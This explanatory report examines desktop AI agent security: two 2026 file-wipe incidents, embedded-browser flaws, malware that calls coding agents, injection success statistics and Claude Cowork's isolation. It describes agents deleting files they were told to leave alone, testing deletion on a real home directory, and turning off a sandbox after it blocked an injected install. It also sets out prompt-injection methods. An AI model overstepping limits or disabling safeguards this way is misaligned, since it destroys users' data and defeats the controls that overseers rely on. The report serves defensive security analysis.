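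The disagreement is mostly about defaults. Anthropic's September 2026 documentation lists no isolation requirement for auto mode and describes a sandbox as an additional layer of defence. So Claude Code starts with a check that sometimes fails, and the sandbox, which the operating system enforces, is optional. That is probably acceptable for fixing a bug when the project has a copy on another server and the laptop holds no valuable keys. A developer whose home folder contains the keys to a production system should first turn on the sandbox and make those keys inaccessible from inside it.

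## Two accidental deletions on developers' computers in 2026

In August and September 2026, two developers reported that Claude Code had deleted large parts of their work. In both cases, with no attacker involved, the agent wrote a deletion script, ran it with the developer's privileges, and removed files that nobody had asked it to touch.

### September: a test copy that led back to the originals

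The developer in the September case, whom the agent addressed as Craig, used Claude Code on Windows to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, Craig set eleven repair jobs and told the agent to repair and test copies of the relevant files and leave the originals alone. The first ten jobs went smoothly, but the last required a new "mirror", the copy of the project that Craig used for testing.

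Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote another script to delete the old mirror first. The old mirror contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that has no contents of its own and points to another folder, so programs that open it can read, change or delete the other folder's files.

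If mirror\data is a junction to project\data, deleting mirror\data\prices.csv deletes the live price file, even though the path seems to lie inside the mirror. The safe way to clear such a mirror is to delete the junction itself, which removes only the pointer.

The agent's script was a Python program with a guard against following symbolic links, according to the Czech site volny.centrum.cz. A symbolic link is another kind of pointer to a file or folder, common on Linux and macOS. Windows gives symbolic links and junctions different type tags, so a check for symbolic links alone can treat a junction as an ordinary folder. The script followed the junctions and emptied the folders they pointed to. According to Craig's analysis, it left the junctions themselves in place.

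The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and Craig attributed the other 48,218 to the live project. The 48,218 figure comes from subtraction, so it depends on Craig being right about which files belonged where.

The script deleted about 540 files a second. If it had printed each name, the output would have filled a 50-line terminal window more than ten times a second. If a user had taken ten seconds to notice a problem and stop the script, it would have deleted about 5,400 files by then. The clearest warning might have been how long the script ran, since deleting 7,332 files at that rate would have taken only about 14 seconds. The agent reported the damage in a message that began "Craig — stop and read this", but Antipov notes that the script had already finished.

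Craig also lost the project's local history. Git keeps that history in a hidden folder called .git, usually inside the project, and the script deleted the parts that held the contents of saved versions, the pointers to branches, and the record of where those pointers had been. The index, Git's list of tracked files, survived with 7,221 paths, so Git could still list the files' names but not restore their contents. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) concludes that a local repository is not an independent backup, because one deletion can destroy both the files and their history. Craig admitted to having no current copy in a remote repository.

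The account rests on one Reddit post, which the poster has since deleted. The mechanism is believable, because junctions do behave this way, but Antipov found no independent confirmation of how many files Craig lost. TechRadar's first report, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, used the word "allegedly", and later coverage repeats the same figures without a second witness.

### August: a safeguard tested on the real home directory

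The evidence for the August case is somewhat better, since a named developer described it in public. In *Bad news*, a thread on the social network X, Sebastien Guillemot (2026) wrote that his agents kept filling /tmp, the computer's folder for temporary files, with gigabytes of data. He asked Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, to give each agent its own part of /tmp that would disappear afterwards. Fable pointed out that an agent might stay open for a week and still need its files, and wrote a script to detect which agents were running. Guillemot replied that the script felt too complicated.

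Fable then started an adversarial review of its own design, which Guillemot had not requested. The review triggered Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and the session switched first to the model Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 found that a symbolic link in /tmp could lead the clean-up to data stored elsewhere. It wrote a delete script meant to work only inside /tmp, and tested it by trying to delete Guillemot's home directory, the folder that holds a user's files and settings. The deletion went ahead. The temporary files Guillemot had wanted to remove survived, along with the agents' session logs.

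The text of Guillemot's thread gives neither the size of the loss nor the exact programming error. Both come from Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, which attributes the deletion to a variable collision. A variable is a name that stands for a value in a program, and here the test and the clean-up used the same one. An error of this kind could work as follows, with TARGET as an invented name:

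1. The script creates a scratch folder for the test and stores its location in TARGET.
2. To test the safeguard, the script changes TARGET to the home directory and tries to delete it, expecting a refusal.
3. The script then clears up after the test by deleting whatever TARGET names, which is now the home directory.

In this reconstruction, even if the safeguard had correctly refused in the second step, the ordinary delete command in the third would still have removed everything. Guillemot's description suggests a simpler failure, in which the safeguard let the deletion through. Either way, the mistake was to use the real home directory. The safeguard could have failed during the test, so the test should have used an empty test folder, which would have worked just as well.

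The session logs survived, so Guillemot could use them to check the order of events, including the two model switches, but they can't prove that the switches caused the deletion. Tom's Hardware suggests that the move to a weaker model may have contributed. This is possible, since Opus 4.8 wrote both the script and the test. But Opus 4.8 also spotted the danger from symbolic links, and newer models have made comparable mistakes. In the same month, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, also from Tom's Hardware, reported that Opus 5 had mistaken a user's home directory for a temporary backup.

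Guillemot recovered most of his data. Many files were on GitHub, and OpenAI's Codex pieced others together from fragments on the disk. Such recovery is not always possible. In December 2025, Claude Code ran a deletion command on another user's Mac that listed three project folders and, by accident, the home directory (Willison, 2025). Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* says recovery failed there because the solid-state drive had already cleared the freed space, a routine function called TRIM. Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it has an interest in such stories.

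### Which controls would have helped

| Control | September: project on Windows | August: home directory |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Probably not | Perhaps, if the prompt showed the home directory as the target |
| Write limit to the project folder | Only if the limit excluded the live files | Yes, for everything outside that folder |
| Earlier snapshot, out of the agent's reach | Recovery up to the snapshot | Recovery up to the snapshot |
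| Remote backup | Recovery up to the last copy | Recovery up to the last copy |

In Manual mode, Craig would have seen one request to run a clean-up script, rather than 55,550 requests to delete individual files. If he had read the script carefully, he would have found its guard against symbolic links, which might have reassured him. Guillemot had a better chance of noticing the danger, because a test that deletes a home directory looks alarming when the prompt shows its code. If the prompt showed only the test script's name, he would have had to open the script and trace the variable through it.

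A prompt can mislead the user even when it shows the full command. The CyberSec Guru reports that Claude Code tried to clear an application's cache at the Mythic Society, an Indian organisation that was digitising inscriptions. The command named the right folder, but an error in its nested quotation marks turned it into a deletion across the whole system. To spot the error, the user would have needed to work out how the shell would interpret each layer of quotation marks.

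A write limit enforced by the operating system works even if nobody reads the script. In August it would have blocked the deletion of the home directory whatever the variable contained, unless Guillemot had started the agent in that directory. In September, if Craig had opened the live project as the agent's working folder, the limit would have permitted every unwanted deletion. Preventing them would then have required a narrower limit around the mirror that also checked where each junction led. In any case, Claude Code's built-in sandbox was not available on native Windows.

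A post on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, describes a similar problem with redirected folders. The user had mapped Downloads, Documents and other personal folders to a second drive, and reported that Codex deleted about 240 GB from that drive.

Some developers add protections beyond a write limit. One commenter in *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, runs the agent in a container and under a separate user ID. The commenter didn't want to rely on file permissions alone because they didn't know whether other accounts could change any important files on the machine.

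Snapshots and backups don't prevent a deletion, but they make it reversible. A snapshot preserves the state of a disk at one moment. Reddit users suggested that Craig try Shadow Copy, Windows' snapshot feature, which helps only if Windows made a copy before the accident. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi*, nobody has said how much Craig recovered.

Pushing work to GitHub, the usual advice, would not have saved all of the lost files. Git's index listed 7,221 paths, while Craig counted 48,218 lost files. Most of the lost files must therefore have been Git's own internal files or files that Git did not track, such as data. A push would have preserved the committed code and its history, but the untracked files needed an ordinary backup.

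Any backup copy also has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. NewMaxx (2026), in *Claude Code deletes developers’ production setup, including its database and snapshots*, shared a March report of an agent that deleted a live database and the snapshots meant to protect it. Software without a language model can do the same. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* reproduces a bug report that Steam, a games platform, deleted every file its user owned, including those on a connected 3 TB backup drive. Most of the important files survived because they were also in the cloud. A remote repository gives weaker protection if the agent has credentials to overwrite its history.

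### Careless users or poor defaults

Reddit users mostly blamed Craig. The discussion drew more than 1,400 responses, and an automatic summary quoted by TechRadar called the loss "a major skill issue" because the project had no remote backup. Product Talk's *How to Use Claude Code Safely*, a guide for non-technical readers, also makes users responsible for the guardrails, telling them never to let Claude do anything on their machine that they don't understand.

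In *When an AI agent gets filesystem access*, the anonymous blogger claudenews (2026) agrees that developers need remote version control but thinks the product also failed. The blogger argues that many developers wouldn't think about junctions until one had caused them problems, and proposes that agents refuse by default to touch folders that lead outside the workspace and ask for clearer confirmation before destructive operations. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity reported that the agent wiped the main drive without asking after being told to delete the working folders from one session.

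Neither TechRadar's fuller account nor Antipov's includes a response from Anthropic. Anthropic's general security advice is to review all suggested changes before approving them and to consider development containers for extra isolation. Reviewing every change fits Manual mode better than auto mode, which Anthropic had made the default on several plans shortly before both deletions. Guillemot doesn't say in his thread which mode he was using.

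The criticism of Craig's backups is fair, but better backups would only have made the loss easier to repair. Craig had told the agent to leave the live files alone. Craig would also have needed to know that a guard against symbolic links can miss junctions to follow Product Talk's rule, and the model got this wrong when it wrote the script.

Once a script is running, the operating system rather than the harness would have to enforce the refusal the blogger proposes, and a limit around the whole workspace would still leave the live project exposed if it was inside. A vendor could instead have the harness take a snapshot before the agent runs any script that deletes files, and store it where the agent's account can't remove it. This would use disk space and add some delay, but it would work without the user, the model or a classifier having to recognise the faulty script in advance.

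## Attacks that reach a developer's computer through the coding agent

The two deletions involved no attacker, but an attacker can try to gain the same power over a developer's files by putting text where the coding agent will read it, or by running a program that starts the agent directly. If the model follows the attacker's text, the result is indirect prompt injection. Some recent attacks didn't require misleading the model, because the product around it gave web pages abilities they don't have in an ordinary browser.

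### What the web adds to local rights

An ordinary browser keeps web pages from reading the visitor's disk, and strangers normally can't control the programs in a developer's shell that can read it. A coding agent with a browser reads pages, mostly written by strangers, while running with the developer's privileges, so text on a page can end up directing what the agent does with those privileges.

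Oasis Security, which sells access controls for AI agents, found that a crafted link could carry an injected prompt into Claude, and that the attack could do more when Claude had access to the user's computer. In the web version, it could steal only data that Claude could already see. Users of Claude Desktop commonly install extensions that give the agent access to their computer, and a link aimed at Anthropic's own file-system extension could let an attacker read and write local files and eventually run code.

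Claude Desktop's extensions run outside any sandbox, unlike Chrome's, which run in a sandboxed process, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*. The article describes three extensions in which the security company Koi found flaws that could turn web content into commands.

Jha and colleagues distinguish the information that influences an agent from its operational authority, meaning the actions it may perform. Adding a browser mainly increases the information, and adding a shell mainly increases the authority. Security reviewers who assess each feature separately can approve both without noticing that content from the browser could influence the commands the agent runs in the shell.

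Developers benefit from a coding agent that can open the web page it has just built, because it can check the layout and click the buttons, much as it runs tests to check other code. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, agents can open pages, inspect their content, take screenshots and test web applications. GitHub (2026) announced in July that these tools were generally available and on by default.

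### Three rules of an ordinary browser

On 29 October 2026, Forever Security published a study of the browsers built into Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Its researcher Gal Weizman tested them against three rules, which Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* sets out:

1. A web page cannot run commands on the computer.
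2. A local file opened in the browser cannot read the user's other files.
3. Only the browser decides what the address bar shows.

The second rule matters even to people who never knowingly open a suspicious file. Scripts in a web page saved to disk still run when someone opens the page. Developers routinely copy whole repositories from strangers, so a page on their computer may be a stranger's work that they downloaded a minute ago.

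Each vendor had loosened the rules on its built-in browser so that the AI could preview a local project or read what a tab displayed. In every product, one of the browser's rules then failed. Forever calls the pattern EMBRACE, for an embedded browser that the product trusts like a real one.

The company sells software that monitors AI agents on employees' computers, so it benefits from alarming results. Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, makes the same point but considers the technical details well documented. Two of the vendors also fixed the flaws, which is some confirmation that they were real.

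Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) had already described attacks that exploited similar weaknesses in several browsers with built-in agents, and attributed them to poor isolation. It compared them to old attacks in which one website steals data from another or takes actions there in the visitor's name. Browser makers spent years building defences against those older attacks, and a new product that loosens these defences must replace them.

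### Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop: one file reads the disk

The most serious failures involved the second rule. A project's preview page often needs to load its own images, scripts and data from nearby files, so a strict ban on reading local files would break the preview. OpenAI's *In-app browser*, the documentation for the Codex browser, lists "file-backed previews" among the browser's intended uses.

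Codex had no folder limit, so a local page could read any file the user could. VS Code and Claude Desktop tried to restrict a page to its project folder, but their check didn't cover web workers, which are background scripts that a page can start. A worker could therefore read files anywhere on the disk.

In all three products, the attack needed one click on a link that the assistant supplied while setting up a project that looked like an ordinary financial report. Nothing visible happened after the click. On Forever's test machine, the linked page collected SSH keys, access tokens for the package registry npm, and .env files, and sent them to an outside server.

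The Codex flaw also undermined the product's sandbox, which by default lets commands read widely but blocks their network access. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that files containing keys may remain readable, and the sandbox relies on the network block to prevent direct uploads. That block didn't cover pages in the built-in browser, which had network access. The flaw let a page read files as well, so it could both read them and upload them.

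OpenAI had limited a different risk by keeping the developer's regular profile, cookies and signed-in pages out of the Codex browser. This leaves very little in S, the signed-in sessions in the formula for reach, but file access can restore access to some of them. Spcnet.it's *EMBRACE* (2026) points out that a real attacker could also collect the session databases of other browsers on the machine, although those files would be harder to use if the browser encrypts its cookies.

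### Cursor: from a web page to a running program

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a security flaw in its browser, which let any web page place content in the agent's input box. This is convenient when a developer wants to point at part of her own page and ask for a change, but it gave strangers' pages the same access.

Forever's test page showed a harmless-looking button and hid an instruction for the agent behind it. The agent turned the instruction into an installation command and asked for permission to run it. Pressing Enter once approved the command, which opened the computer's Calculator. An attacker could have started any program with the developer's privileges.

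Cursor's sandbox blocked the command at first. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Weizman told Help Net Security that, in recent research on downloads, his company had seen agents do the same without asking permission. The attack didn't work every time, and its success depended on the model.

The retry is a more general problem than the faulty browser, because a coding agent treats a blocked installation as one more error to get around, and agents are good at that. A sandbox that the agent can switch off is closer to a permission prompt than to a limit set by the operating system.

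### Copilot: a false address

GitHub Copilot's browser preview broke the third rule. It let a page report its own address and checked only that the text looked like a web address. Forever's page used this to display GitHub's login address above a fake sign-in form.

A developer who typed her password into the form would have given the attacker access to her account, though this flaw exposed no files and ran no code. The agent couldn't have warned her, because its own list of open tabs contained the same false address.

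Knostic, another security vendor, had earlier reached a similar result in Cursor. Its researchers built a malicious MCP server and used it to insert code into Cursor's built-in browser and show a fake login page. The developer had to install the server first.

### Which flaws have a fix

| Product | Report or confirmation | Vendor's response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Forever reported it on 23 July 2026 | Anthropic declined the report, but accepted an equivalent one from Noma Security, filed on 24 July | No public confirmation of a fix |
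| Codex | Forever reported it on 27 July | No reply to Forever; OpenAI told The Register that it was working on a solution | Open on 29 October |
| VS Code | Forever reported it on 10 September | Microsoft declined the report | Open on 29 October |
| Cursor | Forever reported it on 10 September | No reply to Forever | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Forever confirmed it on 26 September | GitHub found and fixed it before Forever had filed a report | Fixed on 13 October, in version 1.1.29 |

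Release notes since then don't show whether Codex and VS Code are safe. Cornelißen found no matching fix in the notes for VS Code 1.144.0 or Codex 0.166.0, both from late October. Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) mentions no such fix in its summary of version 1.145, released on 4 November. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) describes Codex 0.169.1, which OpenAI released on 18 November, only as a maintenance update.

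Release notes that don't mention a fix are weak evidence of whether one was made. Cursor fixed its flaw without publishing an advisory or naming the version that contained the fix, and OpenAI or Microsoft could have done the same. It is sensible to assume that each company's product remains vulnerable until that company confirms a fix.

Weizman recommends that teams using either product list the projects each machine trusts and check those projects' HTML files for the pattern in Forever's technical report. Cornelißen suggests a simpler precaution, which is to open unfamiliar local pages in a regular browser because it restricts them far more. He also advises developers to read a stranger's repository before asking an agent to set it up, and to sign in to websites only in their regular browser.

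### Whether trusting a folder is consent

Microsoft and Anthropic both declined Forever's reports, citing Workspace Trust, a prompt where developers say whether they trust a project's folder when they open it. Both vendors treat that prompt as the security boundary. In their view, a developer who trusts the folder accepts the risk of whatever the project contains, so a malicious page inside it does not cross a boundary.

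There is a reasonable case for this. A trusted project can do a lot of harm, since its tests, installation scripts and hooks run with the developer's privileges. An attacker who can persuade someone to trust a folder hardly needs a flaw in the browser. Permission prompts also have to be limited, and opening a project is a natural time to show one.

Weizman responds that developers have no real choice. "Not trusting a project inside an AI harness makes it unusable," he told Help Net Security, so everyone agrees, and in practice the prompt protects nobody. He gave no figures, and "everyone" is surely too strong. But in Anthropic's own experiment with dangerous commands, 13.6% of testers refused, which suggests that a routine prompt would stop few people. Workspace Trust also appears before the developer has had much chance to look at the project.

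A second objection is that the vendors seem to have meant trust to cover less than the whole disk. VS Code and Claude Desktop had a check that was supposed to keep a local page inside its project folder even after the developer had trusted the project. That check would have had no purpose if trust covered the whole disk, so the web worker got past the vendors' own limit. Anthropic's decisions also support this objection, since it declined Forever's report but accepted Noma's report of the same problem, filed a day later.

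The dispute affects users because a vendor fixes the code when it regards a problem as a flaw, but may only add or improve a warning when it regards the problem as a matter of consent. The Hacker News (2025) reported on more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools, including several ways to make an agent read a sensitive file through prompt injection. Cursor and two other products received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for this problem, whereas Anthropic addressed it in Claude Code with a security warning.

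Microsoft and Anthropic have a strong case when a trusted project runs its own build script and the script turns out to be malicious. Their case is much weaker for a preview page. Few developers would expect that agreeing to work on a financial report also lets one of its pages read their SSH keys, so accepting the prompt doesn't mean they consented to that.

### Malware that uses an agent already on the machine

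Malicious software can also start a coding agent and give it instructions directly. In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects, on npm. When a developer installed one, a script in the package looked for the coding agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It started any it found with permission prompts switched off and told them in plain English to search the disk for cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets.

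The malware also collected access tokens with ordinary code and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories under the victims' accounts. The Nx maintainers traced the compromise to a flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub workflows, which let the attackers steal the token for publishing packages.

The malware already ran under the developer's account, so using the agents didn't change any of the three parts of its reach (D, C and S). It did make the malware more flexible. Ordinary malware needs a programmed list of places to look, whereas an agent can interpret a general request and adapt to an unfamiliar folder. An agent's activity is also harder to notice, because coding agents routinely search through files.

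Permission prompts don't stop this attack, because whoever starts the agent chooses its settings, and here the malware started it. A sandbox that the developer normally enables doesn't help either if the malware can leave it off. But the attacker has to rely on the model, which may refuse a request to search for wallets, so the method is less dependable than ordinary code.

Attackers have also targeted the agents' own software. In July 2025, a month before the Nx compromise, someone tried to alter the code of Amazon Q's VS Code extension. Amazon told Fortune (2025) that it had stopped the attempt and that no customer resources were affected.

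A more successful attack followed on 29 October 2026, the day Forever published its study. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that a tampered version of Anthropic's extension appeared on Open VSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. Microsoft's terms allow only its own products to use its marketplace, so editors such as Cursor depend on Open VSX. According to Cursor, the malicious version was available in its editor for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users.

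The extension looked like the real one but added the attacker's SSH key to the user's list of authorised keys and opened a hidden connection to the attacker's server. It also reported the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that seemed to hold credentials. The attacker could use that list to decide which machines to enter first.

This malware posed as a coding agent, whereas the Nx attack called one. The limits of an ordinary account still gave some protection. The attacker's key works only if the computer accepts SSH connections, and Cursor noted that on most Macs and Windows machines the extension lacked the administrator rights to turn these on. The rest of the malware needed only the user's rights. Attackers can also get in through malicious skills, the add-ons that OpenClaw and similar agents install.

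A sandboxed agent can also cause harm by changing files that software outside the sandbox later runs. In OpenAI's example, an agent alters a copy of Prettier, a code formatter, in the project's folder of installed packages. Git often ignores that folder, so the change may not show up when the developer reviews her work. If her editor runs Prettier whenever she saves a file, the altered code runs outside the sandbox with her full privileges.

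### How often injections succeed

An injection that relies on the model following its instructions succeeds only some of the time, so researchers measure its success as a percentage, whereas an attack on a flaw in a browser's code works until the vendor repairs the flaw.

That percentage matters more as agents take over the browser's work. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents a page from one site from reading data from another. An agent that reads pages from both sites can carry the data across. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* describes tests from January and February 2026 in which researchers stole data across sites through the agent mode of OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. They found the conditions for the same attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, provided that an injection succeeds. They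 conclude that in several of these products, the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

For coding agents, the Trajectory Labs test works out to 720 attack attempts per model in each mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 42 of the 720 succeeded with Codex's Auto-review on, and 137 succeeded in Full Access. Against the three Claude models combined, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded in bypass mode and none in auto mode.

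None of the 2,160 attempts in auto mode succeeded. Even if they were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The real uncertainty is larger because the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and ten runs of one scenario provide less information than ten separate attacks would.

The rates also apply only to a fixed list of scenarios. An adaptive attacker, who studies each failure and rewrites the text, might succeed more often. But the test left out the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions, so attacks on people who use those extensions might succeed less often.

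### Why a low rate can still matter

An attacker can try again, and usually needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

**P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

With Auto-review on, p was 0.0583. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9417 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.548, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 45%. The same calculation for the other measured rates gives:

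| Model and mode | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models, bypass mode | 0.09% | 0.9% | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% | 45% | 95% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% | 88% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding after about 4 attempts in Full Access, 12 with Auto-review, and 770 against the Claude models in bypass mode.

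These figures depend heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent, so that one failure makes the next no more or less likely. Real attempts are often related. The 42 successes against Auto-review could have come from 42 different scenarios, or from as few as five that worked nearly every time. Then an attacker who kept repeating one of the other 67 scenarios would never succeed. If each attack either always worked or never did, repeating a randomly chosen one ten times would succeed about 6% of the time instead of 45%. Trying ten different attacks would raise the figure back towards 45%, and an attacker who learned from each failure could push it higher.

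Suppose 5,000 developers, as many as Cursor's upper estimate for the tampered extension, each have an agent read the same poisoned page once. At a success rate of 0.09%, the attacker would average between four and five successes. That average is the same even if the attempts are closely related, though the actual result may then be either none or a large number.

A developer may reasonably accept a risk of about one in a thousand for a single page, but an agent that reads hundreds of pages a week takes that risk hundreds of times. An attacker who publishes a page can also wait for thousands of agents to read it. Lowering the success rate makes each attempt less promising, and keeping production keys off the machine reduces what the attacker gains from a successful one.

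## Claude Cowork: a desktop agent for office work

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. It shares its foundations with Claude Code but doesn't require a terminal. The user describes the result she wants, such as a presentation or a sorted Downloads folder, and comes back to finished files. Anthropic's launch post, *Cowork* (2026), explains that developers had begun using Claude Code for almost everything besides programming, and that the company wanted to offer other people the same way of working.

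Software engineering made up only 8.7% of Cowork sessions, according to Anthropic figures reported by Notebookcheck, which cover 1.2 million sessions in more than 600,000 organisations. Administration, such as balancing expenses or combining updates from a team, accounted for 33.4% of the work, and writing for 16.4%.

An office worker has fewer ways than a programmer to notice the agent's mistakes. An expense report has no tests to run. If Cowork misreads €18 as €78 on a crumpled receipt, the spreadsheet will still add the figures correctly, but the total will be wrong, and the user will find the mistake only if she compares the figures with the receipts.

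### From a Mac preview to a cloud service

Cowork has changed a great deal since its launch. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Release notes*.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 January | Research preview on macOS, for subscribers to the Max plan |
| 10 February | Windows version |
| 17 March | Dispatch, which controls Cowork from a phone |
| 23 March | Research preview of computer use |
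| 9 April | General availability on macOS and Windows |
| 7 July | Web and mobile versions, with sessions that run in the cloud |
| 16 September | Start of a gradual merger with Claude's ordinary chat |
| 6 October | New tasks on individual plans run only in the cloud |

Until October, subscribers could set Cowork to keep its work on their own computers. Anthropic then removed that setting for the Pro, Max and Ultra plans, and users can't switch back, according to its *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Tasks already started on a computer stay there until the user finishes them. Anthropic suggests Claude Code to people who want to run new tasks locally.

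Companies can still choose between cloud and local sessions, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. By default, cloud sessions are on for Team plans and off for Enterprise plans.

The move makes Cowork a borderline case of a workstation agent. In a cloud session, the harness runs on Anthropic's servers, so only part of Cowork runs on the user's computer. But the Claude Desktop app there still follows commands from the harness to read and write her files, operate her browser and click in her applications, all under her account. Only local sessions clearly meet all four conditions of the definition.

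### Which actions run in isolation

In a local session, Cowork isolates the shell commands and code that Claude writes by running them in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* states that the rest of the agent runs directly on the user's computer, including the loop that chooses actions and the tools that read and write files.

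In a cloud session, both the loop and the code run in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic creates a new sandbox for each session and destroys it afterwards. The sandbox's network traffic has to pass through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure, and it can't connect to the user's home or company network.

| Route | Where the action takes place | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Code and shell commands | A sandbox at Anthropic, or a virtual machine in a local session | Isolation, plus a list of allowed internet addresses |
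| Files | The user's own disk | Only folders that she has connected |
| Connectors | An outside service such as Gmail or Slack | Her rights in that service and her settings for each tool |
| Browser | Her computer | A blocklist of high-risk sites and automated checks |
| Computer use | Her own desktop | Permission for each application, with no sandbox |
| Local MCP servers | Her computer | The rights of her account, as for any program |

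The Claude Desktop app, not the operating system, enforces the folder limit, so a bug in the app could expose the rest of the disk. Under the strict formula for reach, R, connecting only one folder therefore removes nothing from R. In practice, the limit is still much stronger than a list of allowed commands in Claude Code. Cowork's shell commands run on a separate physical or virtual machine, so the model can't use them to get around the limit unless it escapes the isolation.

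Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does," so a sandboxed agent with a mail connector can still send mail. The list of allowed internet addresses doesn't apply to web search, web fetching, MCP connections or the Chrome extension.

Isolation also doesn't keep the user's documents private from Anthropic. A cloud session processes copies of the user's files on the company's servers. If the user deletes a task, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days. In *Agents on the Desktop*, Ng writes that he keeps highly confidential work away from commercial desktop agents because their data-retention terms are obscure and might change overnight. He adds that a confidential document could lose its legal privilege, which protects it from disclosure in court, through a small misstep. Local sessions only partly address these concerns, since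 the model still runs on its provider's servers.

### One expense report by three routes

Suppose an employee returns from a trade fair with photos of 40 receipts in a folder. The airline and hotel have emailed their invoices. Her company records expenses in an old desktop program that has no connector. She asks Cowork to prepare and submit her expense report.

**Files.** She connects the receipts folder, and the desktop app sends copies of the photographs to the cloud session. Claude reads the amounts, writes a short program to build a spreadsheet, and saves the spreadsheet beside the receipts. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* lists this kind of job among its examples. An error in the program like those that deleted the two developers' files can damage only what is in the sandbox.

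Claude can also change the original files through the desktop app. Cowork asks for permission before permanently deleting a file in every permission mode. That prompt covers only deletions, so Claude could save a wrong figure in last month's report without triggering it.

**Connectors.** Claude searches her mailbox for the invoices through a connector. Until July, the Microsoft 365 connector could only search and read. It can now also send email, change calendar events, and create or update files in OneDrive and SharePoint, if the company's administrators allow it.

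The mailbox also contains text from strangers, so an injected instruction in an invoice could lead Claude to send mail on an attacker's behalf.

**Computer use.** To enter the figures in the old expense program, Claude has to operate it through the screen. It asks for permission to use the program, takes screenshots to find the right fields, types the amounts and clicks "Submit".

Claude uses connectors first to work with outside services and applications, then a browser, then the screen, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. Anthropic's reasons for this order are speed and reliability. For example, reading Slack messages through a connector takes seconds, while clicking through Slack takes much longer and leads to more errors. The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026) calls computer use a fallback.

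Each method in this order generally has wider reach than the one before it. A connector covers one service through a fixed set of tools, whereas a click can do anything the application allows. Claude therefore tends to use the method with the fewest technical limits when a task has no suitable connector, which is most likely with old or unusual office software.

Browser access lies somewhere in between and depends on which browser Claude uses. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* describes a built-in browser that is separate from the user's own logins and tabs, unless she signs in there or imports her cookies. With the Chrome extension, Claude works in her usual browser and can reach the websites she is signed in to. Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat* says that Claude opens these pages "as you". In both cases, the traffic comes from her computer, so a website can't easily detect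 that an agent is visiting.

### What computer use can see and do

When Anthropic released the computer use preview in March, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Claude gets computer use capabilities in preview* (2026) described it as giving Claude "the keys" to the user's computer. Claude asks permission before using each application, but one approval covers many clicks. Anthropic blocks investment and trading platforms and cryptocurrency applications by default. It advises users to block other sensitive applications, including banking, healthcare portals and dating apps.

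Claude sees whatever appears in its screenshots, including other people's personal information. In the automatic permission mode, a separate check can also include the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy in its record of the check. The company therefore recommends closing sensitive files and applications before Claude starts using the computer. It strongly advises against computer use for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information and applications that contain other people's personal data. Following this advice strictly would rule out much of the work of a personnel, legal or customer-service department.

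Links can also bypass the limits between applications. If Claude clicks a link in an approved email program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude but can't stop the link from opening. An attacker could use such a link to leak data.

Other safeguards depend on models. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid transferring funds, trading stocks and entering sensitive data, but warns that Claude may still do these things. According to Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), the company also scans the model's activations, the internal values it computes as it works, for signs of prompt injection. The success rates in the previous section came from tests of coding agents with a browser, so they don't show how often injections succeed in ordinary desktop programs.

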